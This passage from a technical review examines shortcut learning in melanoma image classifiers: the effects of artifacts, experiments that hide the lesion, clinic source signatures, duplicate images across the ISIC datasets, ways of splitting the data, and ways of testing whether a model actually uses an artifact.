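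The closest evidence comes from Katsch and colleagues, who pasted common artifacts onto dermoscopic images. Sizikova and colleagues describe what appears to be the same tool as adding bubbles, rulers and ink. Katsch and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects both the share of true cases a classifier finds and the share of its positive results that are correct. With artifacts on every test image, this area fell by 0.030 for ResNet-34, which classifies the whole picture, by 0.045 for Faster R-CNN, which first draws a box around the lesion, and by only 0.011 for Mask R-CNN, which also traces the lesion's outline.

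The losses became significant only when at least 40% of the test images had artifacts. Performance also fell when the researchers added artifacts to only one class of training images. Because the results combine several artifacts, they could hide differences between them, such as a large effect from ink and none from bubbles.

General robustness benchmarks don't settle how dark corners, hair and gel bubbles affect skin classifiers. Maron, Schlager and colleagues, in *A benchmark for neural network robustness in skin cancer classification*, tested four networks on altered versions of 319 biopsied lesions, and all four were susceptible. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024), in *MedMNIST-C*, include black corners and camera text among their alterations for skin images, but no hair or bubbles. They average their comparison of network designs over 12 datasets, most of which don't show skin.

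Neither gel borders nor reflections correlated with melanoma in the ISIC 2019 figures from Bissoto and colleagues, and no published test seems to show how either affects classifier scores. Reflections did have a correlation of 0.16 with benign keratosis in one set of labels. A reflection on the lesion would probably obscure it by washing out the pigment. If a classifier had also learned the link with keratosis, a reflection on the skin beside the lesion should lower its malignancy score.

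## Classifying skin lesions with the lesion hidden

An insertion test measures the effect of an artifact that someone already suspects, but background-only training can detect shortcuts without a particular artifact in mind. Researchers cover the lesion in every photograph, train a network on what remains, and check whether it can still tell melanomas from benign lesions. If it can, something other than the look of the lesion must be associated with the diagnosis. In 2019, Bissoto and colleagues found that a network did far better than guessing even when a black box covered about 70% of each picture.

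### Three ways to cover a lesion

They used the same 2,594 ISIC images and 872 Atlas images that they later labelled for artifacts. The images show melanomas, nevi and seborrheic keratoses, which are common harmless growths. The researchers made three altered copies of each one:

1. They turned every pixel inside the lesion's outline black. This removes the colours and patterns but leaves the silhouette.
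2. They covered the silhouette with a black rectangle, which hides the border but still gives the lesion's approximate length and width.
3. They enlarged the rectangle to at least 250 by 250 pixels in a picture of 299 by 299, or 70% of the area.

They trained a fresh Inception-v4 network on each version, including the unaltered one, and tested it on images altered in the same way. For ISIC, they repeated this with ten random splits, training on 70% of the images and testing on the rest. In a harder test, they trained on all the ISIC images and tested on the Atlas. The table gives the AUCs.

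| Images given to the network | Trained and tested on ISIC | Trained on ISIC, tested on the Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Lesion blacked out | 0.773 | 0.723 |
| Rectangle over the lesion | 0.771 | 0.713 |
| Box over about 70% of the picture | 0.711 | 0.715 |

The standard deviation across the ten runs was below 0.02 in every case, so luck doesn't explain the results. As a check, the researchers also trained and tested a network on completely black images, which gave an AUC of 0.50. This was almost inevitable, because a network gives identical images identical scores. The result confirms that the mix of diagnoses can't raise the AUC by itself, but it doesn't show whether the black shapes contain information about the lesions under them.

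From these results, Bissoto and colleagues concluded that biases in the image collections inflate the performance of skin lesion classifiers. Their argument has four steps:

1. The large box leaves nothing in the picture that a doctor could use for a diagnosis.
2. A network trained on such pictures still ranks lesions much better than chance.
3. The pictures must therefore contain cues that predict the diagnosis but have nothing to do with the disease.
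4. Networks trained on whole photographs use these cues too.

The AUCs establish that the networks beat chance. The rest of the argument is less secure.

### What the black shapes gave away

The large box was meant to hide the lesion's size but did so imperfectly. The researchers left rectangles that already exceeded 250 pixels unchanged, so a lesion that nearly fills the image still has a larger box. They also centred each box on its lesion. If a lesion lies 60 pixels to the left of the middle, part of its box falls outside the image and the box covers only 60% of the image.

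A 2020 experiment by Bissoto and colleagues makes it possible to estimate how much these leaks matter. To test how much networks depend on the background, they replaced everything outside the lesion with the pixel-by-pixel average of all the training images. In the versions where the lesion is also hidden, the black shape is the only thing that differs between images.

| Images given to the network | ISIC, average background | Change from real background | Atlas, average background | Change from real background |
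|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion visible | 0.815 | −0.048 | 0.771 | −0.064 |
| Lesion blacked out | 0.727 | −0.046 | 0.690 | −0.033 |
| Rectangle over the lesion | 0.670 | −0.101 | 0.672 | −0.041 |
| Box over about 70% of the picture | 0.598 | −0.113 | 0.641 | −0.074 |

A silhouette on a uniform background gave an AUC of 0.727, not far below the 0.773 for a silhouette surrounded by real skin. This is unsurprising, since doctors also look at the shape of a lesion. If the large box had removed all information about the lesion, the AUC should have been 0.50, but it was 0.598 on ISIC and 0.641 on the Atlas. On the Atlas, more than half of the network's advantage over guessing therefore remained with the box in place.

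Lesion size is a real clinical sign, but the size in pixels of the box around a lesion also depends on the photographer's zoom. Bissoto and colleagues noted in 2020 that no guidelines keep lesion sizes comparable between images.

A lesion's position in the photograph matters too. The researchers took selected photographs and looked up the images whose features a network had computed as most similar. Networks trained with boxes grouped lesions by size and position. One of them, trained on average backgrounds, even grouped photographs with coloured patches, which it could not detect. The researchers attributed this to position in the picture. Patches accompany only benign lesions in the ISIC archive, so a network could classify a lesion as benign because it is where lesions usually appear in photographs with patches.

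### What was visible around the box

When the lesion is centred, the large box leaves a visible rim about 24 pixels wide. This rim includes the corners of the picture, where a dark vignette would show, and often the place where a ruler would lie.

In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues trained a second set of their artifact detectors on images with 90% of the pixels covered, to see whether a network could detect artifacts from the remaining 10%. The dashes mark artifacts that the Atlas doesn't contain.

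| Artifact | ISIC, whole image | ISIC, 90% covered | Atlas, whole image | Atlas, 90% covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | 0.982 | 0.979 | – | – |
| Rulers | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.703 | 0.623 |
| Ink | 0.978 | 0.814 | 0.757 | 0.501 |
| Dark corners | 0.956 | 0.807 | 0.860 | 0.927 |
| Gel borders | 0.934 | 0.796 | – | – |
| Hair | 0.940 | 0.793 | 0.870 | 0.714 |
| Gel bubbles | 0.853 | 0.713 | 0.795 | 0.633 |

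Covering 90% of the picture barely affected the detection of patches, perhaps because some patches reach the edge. The network may also have recognised the photographs from the study of schoolchildren's moles by something else, such as their lighting. On the Atlas, dark corners were easier to detect in covered images than in whole ones, perhaps because a network that receives only the edges can't confuse a dark corner with a dark lesion. The network could not detect ink on covered Atlas images.

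A network could thus detect most of these artifacts from a tenth of the picture. The seven artifacts' estimated combined correlation of 0.26 with melanoma in ISIC 2019 would correspond to an AUC of roughly 0.68, if about a fifth of the lesions are melanomas and the combined score follows a bell curve in each group. This figure is rough and comes from a different set of images with nothing covered, but it suggests that visible artifacts and the leaks from the box could explain most of the AUC of 0.711. Subtle differences in equipment may also account for some of it.

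Patches, gel borders and ink did not help in the transfer to the Atlas, so dark corners, hair, and the size and position of the box are the most likely of the known cues to work in both collections.

The skin around a lesion can also hold real evidence about the diagnosis. *The HAM10000 dataset* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) describes the Australian patients in its collection as having severe chronic sun damage, with many brown spots and widened blood vessels that often appear around the lesion. Actinic keratoses, rough patches caused by ultraviolet light, usually lie on badly sun-damaged skin. *Privileged Lesion-Context Relational Distillation for Mask-Free Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) lists redness and pigmentation around a lesion among the features that can support a diagnosis.

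In 2019, Bissoto and colleagues thought the uncovered skin was unlikely to hold meaningful information, because it contains nothing that the standard scoring rules use. But those rules cover only the lesion, and they noted in the same paper that dermatologists also consider the patient's age and the lesion's location. Skin can give hints of both. By 2020, the researchers acknowledged that the skin around a lesion might provide legitimate context.

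The same cue can be both legitimate and misleading. Sun damage is relevant to a patient's risk, but in HAM10000 it also helps to distinguish patients of a skin cancer practice in Queensland from those of a hospital in Vienna. Background-only training can't separate the two kinds of information, since both raise the AUC.

### Whether a network trained on whole photographs does the same

A network trained on images with the lesion covered can use only the parts that remain visible. The network trained on whole photographs has different weights, and Bissoto and colleagues did not test it on covered images.

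Suppose that in some collection of photographs the border of the lesion separates every melanoma from every nevus, and that rulers appear beside 70% of the melanomas and 30% of the nevi. One network trained on the whole photographs might use the border and ignore the rulers, while another might rely heavily on the rulers. In both cases, a new network trained with the lesions covered would get an AUC of 0.70 from the rulers. This result depends on the collection, so it can't be used to tell whether a network trained on the whole photographs relies on rulers.

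In the 2020 experiment, replacing the background with the average image while leaving the lesion visible lowered the AUC on ISIC by 0.048, less than half the drop for images with the large box. Much of the information in the background therefore seems to duplicate what a network can get from the lesion. A network trained on whole photographs has less to gain from the background, although it may still use it.

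Bissoto and colleagues' comparison of similar images also suggests that the networks use different cues. The box-trained networks sorted lesions by size and position, while the network trained on whole photographs grouped pictures with oval outlines, which could come from dark corners, gel bubbles, ink or the border of a large lesion. This evidence is informal, because the researchers chose the example photographs and judged the matches by eye.

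Another experiment in the 2019 study might seem to show that networks neglect the lesion. One network received maps of five dermoscopic structures, including pigment network, globules and streaks, instead of the photograph. It did worse than networks that received only the skin around the lesion. Adding the maps to the whole photograph didn't improve results.

The maps may have been poor inputs. They mark where a structure lies but not how regular it is. A version that included the original colours inside the marked areas should have shown some of that regularity, but it did no better. The annotations were also coarse, and the structures are hard to locate. In the 2018 ISIC challenge, the best program for finding them reached a Jaccard index of only about 0.3.

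To show that a network trained on whole photographs uses the background, researchers have to change the background and test the network on the result. *CAMEO* includes three examples in which a dark synthetic tone replaced the skin around an unchanged lesion. The comparison model's classification flipped, while that of the model trained with the paper's method did not. The comparison model therefore relied on the background, though in this case on its colour rather than on an artifact. A uniform dark background may also have been unfamiliar to the model.

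Heat maps give less decisive evidence. In *The Impact of Lesion Focus on the Performance of AI-Based Melanoma Classification*, Donde (2026) trained a network on whole ISIC 2019 images and inspected heat maps for 40 of them, half of them melanomas. With Grad-CAM, a common method, the highlighted area missed the lesion in 17 images, compared with 11 for RISE and 4 for Sobol'. The network and images were the same each time, so the differences come from the methods. One person sorted all the maps by eye.

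### The comparison with dermatologists

The 2019 result drew attention partly because the network with the large box scored higher than dermatologists, 0.711 against 0.67. The dermatologists' score comes from *Comparing artificial intelligence algorithms to 157 German dermatologists* (Brinker, Hekler and colleagues, 2019). The doctors, almost all from university hospitals, looked at 100 dermoscopic images from the ISIC archive, 80 of nevi and 20 of melanomas. For each image, they chose whether to biopsy or otherwise treat the lesion, or to reassure the patient. Their sensitivity was 74.1% and specificity 60.0%.

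The doctors' yes-or-no answers don't rank lesions, so they can't give an AUC in the same sense as a network's scores. Brinker and colleagues used the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 67%. The AUC would probably have been higher if the doctors had graded their suspicion instead. If their suspicion followed bell curves of equal width for nevi and melanomas, a sensitivity of 74.1% at a specificity of 60.0% would correspond to an AUC of about 0.74, slightly better than the network with the large box.

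The images also differed. Brinker and colleagues found that dermatologists did significantly better on a second set of 100 ordinary close-up photographs, averaging 0.769, and concluded that the result depends largely on which images the test includes. Individual doctors scored from 0.54 to 0.77 on the dermoscopic set, and more than half were still in specialist training. A review, *Analysis of Artificial Intelligence-Based Approaches Applied to Non-Invasive Imaging*, cites another study in which 58 dermatologists averaged 0.79 on 100 other dermoscopic images.

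The 2019 paper includes a better human benchmark for the Atlas. The Atlas records each lesion's score on the 7-point checklist, which adds up points for suspicious dermoscopic features. This score had an AUC of 0.917 on the 872 images, against 0.715 for the network with the large box. Bissoto and colleagues attributed the high figure to the Atlas being a teaching collection with many textbook examples. That is probably right, but it makes 0.67 the wrong benchmark for a network tested on those images.

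A fair comparison would give doctors and the network the same pictures. Brinker's group did this with a network trained on whole photographs. According to the review, the network's specificity on the 100 dermoscopic images was 86.5% at the dermatologists' sensitivity, compared with 60.0% for the dermatologists. No one seems to have run this comparison with a network trained on images with the lesion hidden.

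### One accuracy for four masks

Trivedi, Muppalla and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset*, presented their results on the larger HAM10000 collection as confirmation of the 2019 study. They objected that rectangular boxes ignore the lesion's shape and used masks that preserve it, although the 2019 study had already included silhouettes.

To make the masks, they converted each photograph to grey and used an algorithm to choose the brightness threshold that best separates lesion from skin. They then cleaned up the masks and expanded them by varying amounts. They trained a VGG16 network to label images benign or malignant from either the mask alone or the photograph with the mask covering the lesion.

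| Images given to the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 82.2% |
| Mask alone, four versions | 80.88% each time |
| Photograph with the lesion masked, four versions | 80.06%, 80.88%, 80.88%, 81.7% |

Trivedi and colleagues took the similar figures as a sign that networks can classify lesions without clinically meaningful information. But accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, and it depends on the mix of diagnoses. HAM10000 contains 10,015 images:

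| Diagnosis | Images |
|---|---|
| Nevi | 6,705 |
| Melanomas | 1,113 |
| Benign keratoses | 1,099 |
| Basal cell carcinomas | 514 |
| Actinic keratoses and Bowen's disease | 327 |
| Vascular lesions | 142 |
| Dermatofibromas | 115 |

If melanomas, basal cell carcinomas and the group with actinic keratoses count as malignant, 8,061 images are benign, and a program that always answered "benign" would be right on 80.49% of the collection. Trivedi and colleagues don't give the size of their test set, but if it was a random fifth of the images, its share of benign lesions would typically differ from 80.49% by about 0.9 points. An accuracy of 80.88% is therefore what always answering "benign" would be expected to produce.

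The four networks made exactly the same number of mistakes, which also suggests that they called every lesion benign, since networks trained on such different masks would otherwise be unlikely to match. A network that does this has a sensitivity of zero and an AUC of 0.50. The paper reports neither figure, so its results are compatible with the networks having learned nothing from the masks.

Even the network trained on whole photographs scores only 1.7 points higher than always answering "benign", and it may score lower. Tschandl and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether actinic keratoses and Bowen's disease are true carcinomas. Trivedi and colleagues assigned the labels by searching the web and don't list how they classed this group. If they counted it as benign, always answering "benign" would score 83.75%, more than any of their networks. The study therefore neither confirms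 nor contradicts the 2019 finding.

### Repeats since 2023

No one appears to have published a repeat of the hidden-lesion experiment on a larger skin collection, so the evidence still comes mainly from the images used in 2019. The ISIC archive has grown many times over since then, and the newer images may have different associations. A repeat on HAM10000 could use existing lesion outlines, which cover the whole collection. A neural network drew them and a dermatologist corrected them. Donde used them for the opposite purpose, painting the background white and keeping the lesion.

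*Mask of truth* (2024) extended the method to other medical images, hiding the lungs in chest X-rays and the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, in photographs of the retina. The study gradually enlarged the mask until it covered the whole image, and also tried the reverse, keeping only the lungs or the disc. A series of larger masks shows how far from the lesion the useful information extends, which a single 250-pixel box cannot show.

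They also combined different masks for training and testing. With skin images, a researcher could use this approach to train a network on whole photographs and test it on covered ones, the combination missing from the 2019 study. A fall in AUC to 0.50 would be hard to interpret, because the network would never have seen a large black box in training. If the AUC stayed well above 0.50, however, the network must have been using the box's shape or the surrounding skin and artifacts, the only information left in the image.

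## Image sources, duplicates and mixed collections

Photographs from different clinics differ in size, colour and sharpness, and some clinics contribute far more melanomas than others. Image properties that reveal the clinic or device are called a source signature. A network can use this signature to help predict the diagnosis without relying on the lesion, which may partly explain why networks trained with the lesion hidden still perform well. Public collections also repeat images, which inflates test scores when copies appear in both the training and test sets.

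### Where the public images come from

The first ISIC challenge, in 2016, offered 900 training images and 379 test images, 75 of them melanomas. According to *Comparison of computer systems and ranking criteria for automatic melanoma detection*, the images came from several sources that used different cameras and dermatoscopes. The training sets of the next four challenges were larger:

| Challenge | Training images | Melanomas |
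|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2,000 | 374 (18.7%) |
| 2018 | 10,015 | 1,113 (11.1%) |
| 2019 | 25,331 | 4,522 (17.9%) |
| 2020 | 33,126 | 584 (1.8%) |

The ISIC Archive lists 401,059 training images for the 2024 challenge, 12 times as many as in 2020.

The 2018 training set is HAM10000, which Tschandl and colleagues assembled from a skin cancer practice in Queensland and the dermatology department of the Medical University of Vienna. The Vienna images come from scanned film slides, a digital photograph database and MoleMax, a camera system that doctors use to photograph the same moles at every visit. The last column gives the share of images diagnosed by pathology, the examination of removed tissue under a microscope.

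| Part of HAM10000 | Images | Melanomas | Confirmed by pathology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queensland practice | 2,259 | 342 (15.1%) | 100% |
| Vienna, film slides | 439 | 67 (15.3%) | 100% |
| Vienna, digital photographs | 3,363 | 680 (20.2%) | 77.1% |
| Vienna, MoleMax | 3,954 | 24 (0.6%) | 1.2% |

The MoleMax patients have a high risk of melanoma and usually many moles, which doctors check every 6 to 12 months. Tschandl and colleagues accepted a nevus as benign if it had not changed over three visits or 18 months. For other typical benign lesions, two experts had to reach the same diagnosis independently.

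The 2019 challenge added images from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and 12,413 from BCN20000, a collection from the Hospital Clínic in Barcelona. *BCN20000* (Hernández-Pérez, Combalia and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,857 melanomas (23%) among the Barcelona images, all confirmed by pathology. The collection includes lesions that others leave out, such as those on nails or too large for the dermatoscope. Subtracting the Barcelona images and HAM10000 from the 2019 totals leaves 2,903 images for New York, 552 of them melanomas (19%).

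The 2020 dataset, described in *A patient-centric dataset of images and metadata for identifying melanomas* (Rotemberg, Kurtansky and colleagues, 2021), contains images of 2,056 patients from New York, Brisbane, Barcelona, Vienna and Sydney. Pathologists confirmed every melanoma but examined only 1,424 of the 32,542 benign lesions. Most of the rest were labelled benign because they had not changed in at least six months or because experts agreed they were benign.

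### When the source predicts the diagnosis

In HAM10000, an image's source can help predict whether a lesion is a melanoma, even if no artifact is visible. A program that scored every MoleMax image 0 and every other image 1 would rank 1,089 of the 1,113 melanomas above 3,930 of the 8,902 other lesions. Its AUC would be 0.71, the same as that of the network that Bissoto and colleagues trained on ISIC images with a large box covering the lesion. Within either the MoleMax images or the rest, its AUC would be 0.50 because every lesion would get the same score.

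Knowing an image's source would also help a network that judges lesions well. Suppose an appearance is five times as common among melanomas as among other lesions. In the MoleMax images, the odds of melanoma are 24 to 3,930 before considering appearance, and multiplying them by five gives a probability of 3%. In the other images, the odds start at 1,089 to 4,972, and the same appearance gives a probability of 52%. A network that had learned accurate probabilities from HAM10000 would classify a lesion with that appearance as benign in a MoleMax image but malignant in any other image. It would therefore miss melanomas at a hospital that used MoleMax mainly for suspicious lesions.

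Combining challenge years creates the same problem on a larger scale. In a pool of the 2019 and 2020 training sets, 89% of the melanomas but only 39% of the other lesions come from 2019. Predicting melanoma from the year alone could give an AUC of 0.75. Recognizing the year wouldn't help a classifier on the official 2020 test images, which all come from one year, but it could raise its score on a random fifth of the pool.

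Equalizing the numbers of melanomas and other lesions does not balance their sources. Cassidy, Kendrick and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the ISIC image datasets*, pooled the 2017 to 2020 training sets, removed duplicates, and discarded other lesions until 4,905 remained, the same as the number of melanomas. At most 12% of the melanomas could have come from the 2020 set, but at least 62% of the other lesions did before that last step. If the discarded lesions were chosen at random, that share would have stayed about the same.

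Pewton and Yap appear to have used this balanced set when they found a correlation of 0.34 between dark corners and melanoma, nearly three times the 0.119 that Bissoto and colleagues found within ISIC 2019. Differences between the sources may explain part of the gap. If dark corners are rarer in the 2020 images, pooling the sources would have made the corners look like a stronger sign of melanoma than they are at any one clinic.

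When Pewton and colleagues built a training set without dark corners, they had too few melanomas and added 220 from Fitzpatrick17k, a separate collection of skin photographs. These made up 7% of the melanomas in their training and validation images, and none of the non-melanoma lesions came from that collection. Any trait that distinguished Fitzpatrick17k photographs from the rest would therefore have been a perfect sign of melanoma in these images, much as the coloured patches in ISIC are a sign of benign lesions.

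Rotemberg and colleagues tried to limit such differences in the 2020 images. When a benign lesion had photographs from several visits, they chose one that made the dates for patients with and without melanoma as similar as possible, partly to avoid differences in lighting or camera type between the two groups.

### Whether a network can read the source

For *Skin Deep Unlearning*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei asked ISIC which clinics its images came from, and ISIC pointed them to the link between an image's dimensions and its origin. Eight image sizes covered 98% of their training images from 2017 and 2020. They trained networks to ignore the imaging instrument, using these sizes as stand-ins for it, but warned that size may not identify the instrument in other collections.

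*AI Techniques of Dermoscopy Image Analysis* reports that, among the 2019 images, those from HAM10000 measure 600 by 450 pixels and those from Barcelona 1,024 by 1,024. File dimensions are therefore enough to separate a source with 11% melanomas from one with 23%.

A network doesn't normally receive the original dimensions, because developers shrink every photograph to the same size first. But shrinking leaves traces:

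- Squeezing a 600 by 450 image into a square stretches it by a third in one direction, so a round lesion becomes oval. A square original keeps its proportions.
- The 2020 images range from 307,200 to 24 million pixels. At 299 by 299, each pixel summarises about 270 original pixels of the largest image but only three or four of the smallest, which affects sharpness and noise.
- File compression varies. Cassidy and colleagues found that one resized image in the 2019 set held about four times as much data per pixel as the original, probably because whoever resized it had compressed it less.

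Images can show traces of the clinics and curators that handled them in ways other than dark corners. Tschandl and colleagues corrected the colours of the scanned slides by hand, and the Queensland practice's dermatoscopes differed from those used in Vienna.

*Skin Deep Unlearning* also cites Jackson and colleagues, who showed in 2020 that networks can easily tell camera models apart. This result and the size data make it likely that a network could identify the source of a dermoscopic image, but they don't establish that any particular melanoma classifier uses that information. Training a network to predict the clinic from photographs that all have the same dimensions and compression would directly test whether it can identify the source.

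### Scores on images from elsewhere

If networks rely on source signatures, their scores should fall on images from a new clinic. In *Skin Deep Unlearning*, five standard network designs were trained on ISIC images from 2017 and 2020. Their AUCs were 0.78 to 0.88 on the 100 ISIC images that Brinker and colleagues had shown to dermatologists and 0.76 to 0.82 on the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy. Every design scored 0.02 to 0.08 lower on the Atlas. The 100 ISIC images include only 20 melanomas, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

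The 2019 challenge produced larger drops. Hernández-Pérez and colleagues cite an analysis in which the best methods performed more than 20% worse on images chosen to reflect clinical reality than on an earlier, better-controlled benchmark. The drop can't be attributed to the change of clinic alone, because the newer test also contained harder lesions and diagnoses absent from the training data.

In *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia et al., 2022), the 25 best algorithms classified 47.1% of images with these unfamiliar diagnoses as malignant, which would lead to many unnecessary biopsies. Some of those classifications may have been correct, because 632 of the 2,040 images in this category in the Barcelona test set show non-primary melanoma, which is melanoma that has spread or returned. The rest include scars, inflamed skin and infections.

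Cassidy and colleagues trained 19 networks on their balanced set. The networks had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.80 on the 2020 test images but only 0.46 to 0.56 on the 2017 test images, which is close to chance. The researchers suggested four causes: duplicates among the 2017 test images, too few melanomas there, artifacts, and a small training set. The first two can hardly be responsible, because the researchers found only two duplicates among the 600 test images, and the AUC doesn't depend on the share of melanomas.

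Reliance on the source could also have contributed. If images were discarded at random, most of the pre-2020 images in the training set were melanomas, so a network using the source would tend to classify images resembling the older ones as malignant. Fifteen of the 19 networks flagged more than half of the 2017 melanomas, and AUCs near 0.50 imply that they flagged benign lesions about as often. The networks also started from random weights and had fewer than 8,000 training images, so they may have learned too little about lesions.

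### Duplicates across the ISIC challenges

Leakage occurs when test images, or closely related ones, are also in the training set. A network can then score well by memorising particular pictures. Leakage requires a shared image or lesion, whereas a network can use a source signature on lesions it has never encountered. Removing every duplicate from HAM10000 would therefore leave the MoleMax cue intact.

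Cassidy and colleagues compared the files of the 2016 to 2020 challenges and found 13,976 duplicates with exactly the same data. They deleted 14,310 files from the training sets, including resized copies:

| Training set | Deleted | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 826 | 74 |
| 2017 | 801 | 1,199 |
| 2018 | 10,015 | 0 |
| 2019 | 2,235 | 23,096 |
| 2020 | 433 | 32,693 |

HAM10000, which ISIC published again as part of the 2019 set, accounts for 70% of the total. Each year's official training and test sets shared few exact copies, with three images in 2016, two in 2017 and none in later years. Most of the 433 copies in the 2020 training set come from a clerical error that, according to Rotemberg and colleagues, affected 425 images. They left the copies in so that the published data would match the competition, and listed them in a separate file.

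Combining datasets from different years can put test images in the training set. The 2019 training set contains 2,074 files with "downsampled" in their names, which are smaller copies of older images. Comparing file contents misses these copies because resizing changes the data. Cassidy and colleagues compared the identification numbers in the file names and found that 594 of these files matched images in the 2017 test set, which has 600 images. A network trained on the 2019 set and tested on the 2017 set would have trained on copies of nearly every test image.

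Many researchers combine datasets from different years. Cassidy and colleagues surveyed 35 well-cited papers and found that 22 used more than one dataset, but only five mentioned removing duplicates.

Their own removal of duplicates was probably incomplete. It would miss copies that were both resized and renamed, and each of four methods for finding similar-looking images produced only false matches in 72 hours. A later group had more success with a different tool. For *Early-Stage Melanoma Benchmark Dataset*, they removed 146 images whose ISIC numbers also appeared in the challenges, then found 33 more, nearly a fifth of the total overlap, by comparing the pictures themselves.

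Cassidy and colleagues trained networks only on the cleaned images, so their results don't show how much the duplicates had inflated earlier scores. The inflation depends on how many test images are copies of training images. If a fifth were copies that the network had memorised, a network with 80% accuracy on new lesions would score 84%.

One later audit, *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, checked DermaMNIST, Fitzpatrick17k and HAM10000, the source of DermaMNIST, for duplicates, leakage and wrong labels. It measured the effect of these problems on benchmark results and proposed corrected versions. Some newer work uses cleaned data. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* describes using versions of HAM10000 and BCN20000 that keep all of a patient's lesions in the same set.

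### Several photographs of one lesion

Photographs of the same mole from different angles are not duplicates, and Cassidy and colleagues deliberately kept them. They can still leak information from training to test data if images of one lesion appear in both. BCN20000 has 18,946 images of 5,583 lesions, about 3.4 per lesion. HAM10000 also includes lesions photographed at several magnifications or with two cameras.

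Suppose a researcher puts a random 80% of the images into the training set. If a lesion has k photographs and one of them is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the others is in the training set is

1 − 0.2ᵏ⁻¹

If 80% of photographs are randomly assigned to training and the rest to testing, a test photograph may show a lesion that also appears in the training set. The chance of this is 80% for a lesion with two photographs and 96% for one with three. The network could then recognise the lesion and repeat the diagnosis it had learned, so a correct answer is weak evidence of how it would judge a new lesion.

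Keeping all photographs of a lesion together solves this but requires a lesion number for each image. In the 2019 training set, 2,084 of the 25,331 images have none.

Photographs of different moles on one patient share skin tone, hair, sun damage and often a camera. The 2020 set has about 16 lesions per patient, and all 584 melanomas come from 428 of the 2,056 patients. A program that called every lesion from those 428 patients malignant and every other lesion benign would have an AUC of 0.90.

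A random split would not give a network all of this advantage. At least 272 of the 428 patients have a single melanoma. If that melanoma is in the test set, the training images of that patient show only benign lesions, so recognising the patient would push the network towards the wrong answer. Having lesions from the same patient in both sets can therefore make a score too high or too low.

### How to split the data

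Each way of dividing images into training and test sets rules out some of these problems and leaves others:

| What stays on one side of the split | What this rules out | What can still raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the same image | Memorised pictures | Other photographs of the same lesion |
| All photographs of a lesion | Recognising the lesion | The patient's other lesions |
| All lesions of a patient | Recognising the patient | The clinic's camera, routine and share of melanomas |
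| All images from a clinic | Signatures peculiar to that clinic | Habits that clinics share, such as measuring worrying lesions |

Researchers' names for their data splits are not always reliable. *CAMEO* describes its split of HAM10000 as patient-aware but groups the images by lesion number, so two moles from one patient could still fall on opposite sides of the split. It excludes images with HAM10000 identification numbers from its external test set, but this can miss copies under other numbers.

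Vienna, Barcelona and New York supplied images for both the 2019 and 2020 challenges, so splitting by challenge year doesn't separate the clinics. A split by clinic tests on a clinic that supplied no training images. The 2020 challenge did this in part by including images from a hospital in Athens only in the test set. But ISIC kept the test labels private and the contest website gave one AUC for all the images, so entrants couldn't find out how their networks did on Athens alone.

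A lower score at a new clinic may also mean that its lesions are harder to classify. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could train a second network on other images from the new clinic and test both networks on the same lesions. If the second network also scores poorly, the lesions are probably hard to classify.

### What the archive records about origin

Splitting by device is harder than splitting by patient because device information is often missing. The 2020 images come with the patient's age and sex, the lesion's place on the body, the diagnosis, and patient and lesion numbers. Rotemberg and colleagues say that the clinics did not record the device at the time. They hope that DICOM, a file standard that stores such details alongside the image, will make it possible to record the device in future. BCN20000 adds the date of each photograph but doesn't list the camera, although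 the hospital used three.

The archive's newer collections differ in how well their descriptions identify the device and the site. For MILK10k, released in 2025 with 10,480 images, the archive lists age, sex, body site, skin tone, diagnosis and how doctors established it. It also gives automatic estimates of whether each image shows hair, gel or ink, which would help in a search for artifacts. The description mentions neither the device nor the clinic. For iToBoS, also from 2025, the description names the camera system and gives image counts for the two sites, Barcelona and Queensland.

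## How to tell whether a trained model uses an artifact

A melanoma classifier may recognise a ruler, a purple mark or a particular clinic's camera without its score depending on any of them. Researchers can look inside the network to test whether it recognises an artifact, or change the picture to test whether the score depends on it. People often confuse the two results.

### Readable is not the same as used

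Suppose two classifiers compute the same two features from every photograph. One feature, f₁, measures how irregular the lesion's border is, and the other, f₂, measures how much purple there is. They differ only in the final weights:

- Classifier A: z = 4f₁ + 0f₂ − 2
- Classifier B: z = 4f₁ + 3f₂ − 2

Both classifiers give a score of 0.17 to a nevus with f₁ = 0.1 and no ink. Drawing beside the nevus raises f₂ from 0 to 1, which leaves classifier A's score at 0.17 but raises classifier B's to 0.80. Ink can be detected perfectly from f₂ in either classifier, but only classifier B uses it.

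A network often keeps features that its task doesn't require. Its early layers, for example, respond to strong colours and sharp edges whether or not these help it identify melanoma.

| Method | What it needs | What a positive result means | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | The network's internals and one image | A region influenced this image's score | The map may be wrong, and doesn't show which property of the region mattered |
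| Probe | Internal features and images labelled for the artifact | The features contain information about the artifact | The network may not use that information |
| Concept vector | The same, plus the network's gradients | Moving the features in one direction changes the score | The direction may mix the artifact with things that accompany it |
| Insertion or removal | Edited images and the scores | This edit changes the score | The edit may differ from a real artifact |
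| Generated counterfactual | A second network trained against the classifier | A group of changes together alters the score | The second network may add changes of its own |

### Heat maps

Gradient maps, like those in the Heidelberg ink study, rate each pixel separately. Grad-CAM, the most common alternative, works with larger areas:

1. It takes the grids of filter responses from a late layer of the network.
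2. It calculates how strongly each grid affects the score on average.
3. It adds up the grids, weighted by those effects, and keeps only the positive totals.
4. It stretches the result to the size of the photograph.

Bissoto and colleagues tried heat maps in their 2020 study of seven artifacts but abandoned them because guided backpropagation, a type of gradient map, failed on their complex network and the Grad-CAM maps were too coarse. The final feature grids in Inception-v4 measure 8 by 8, so each cell covers about 37 by 37 pixels of the downsized image. A ruler's ticks and the edge of the lesion can easily fall in the same cell.

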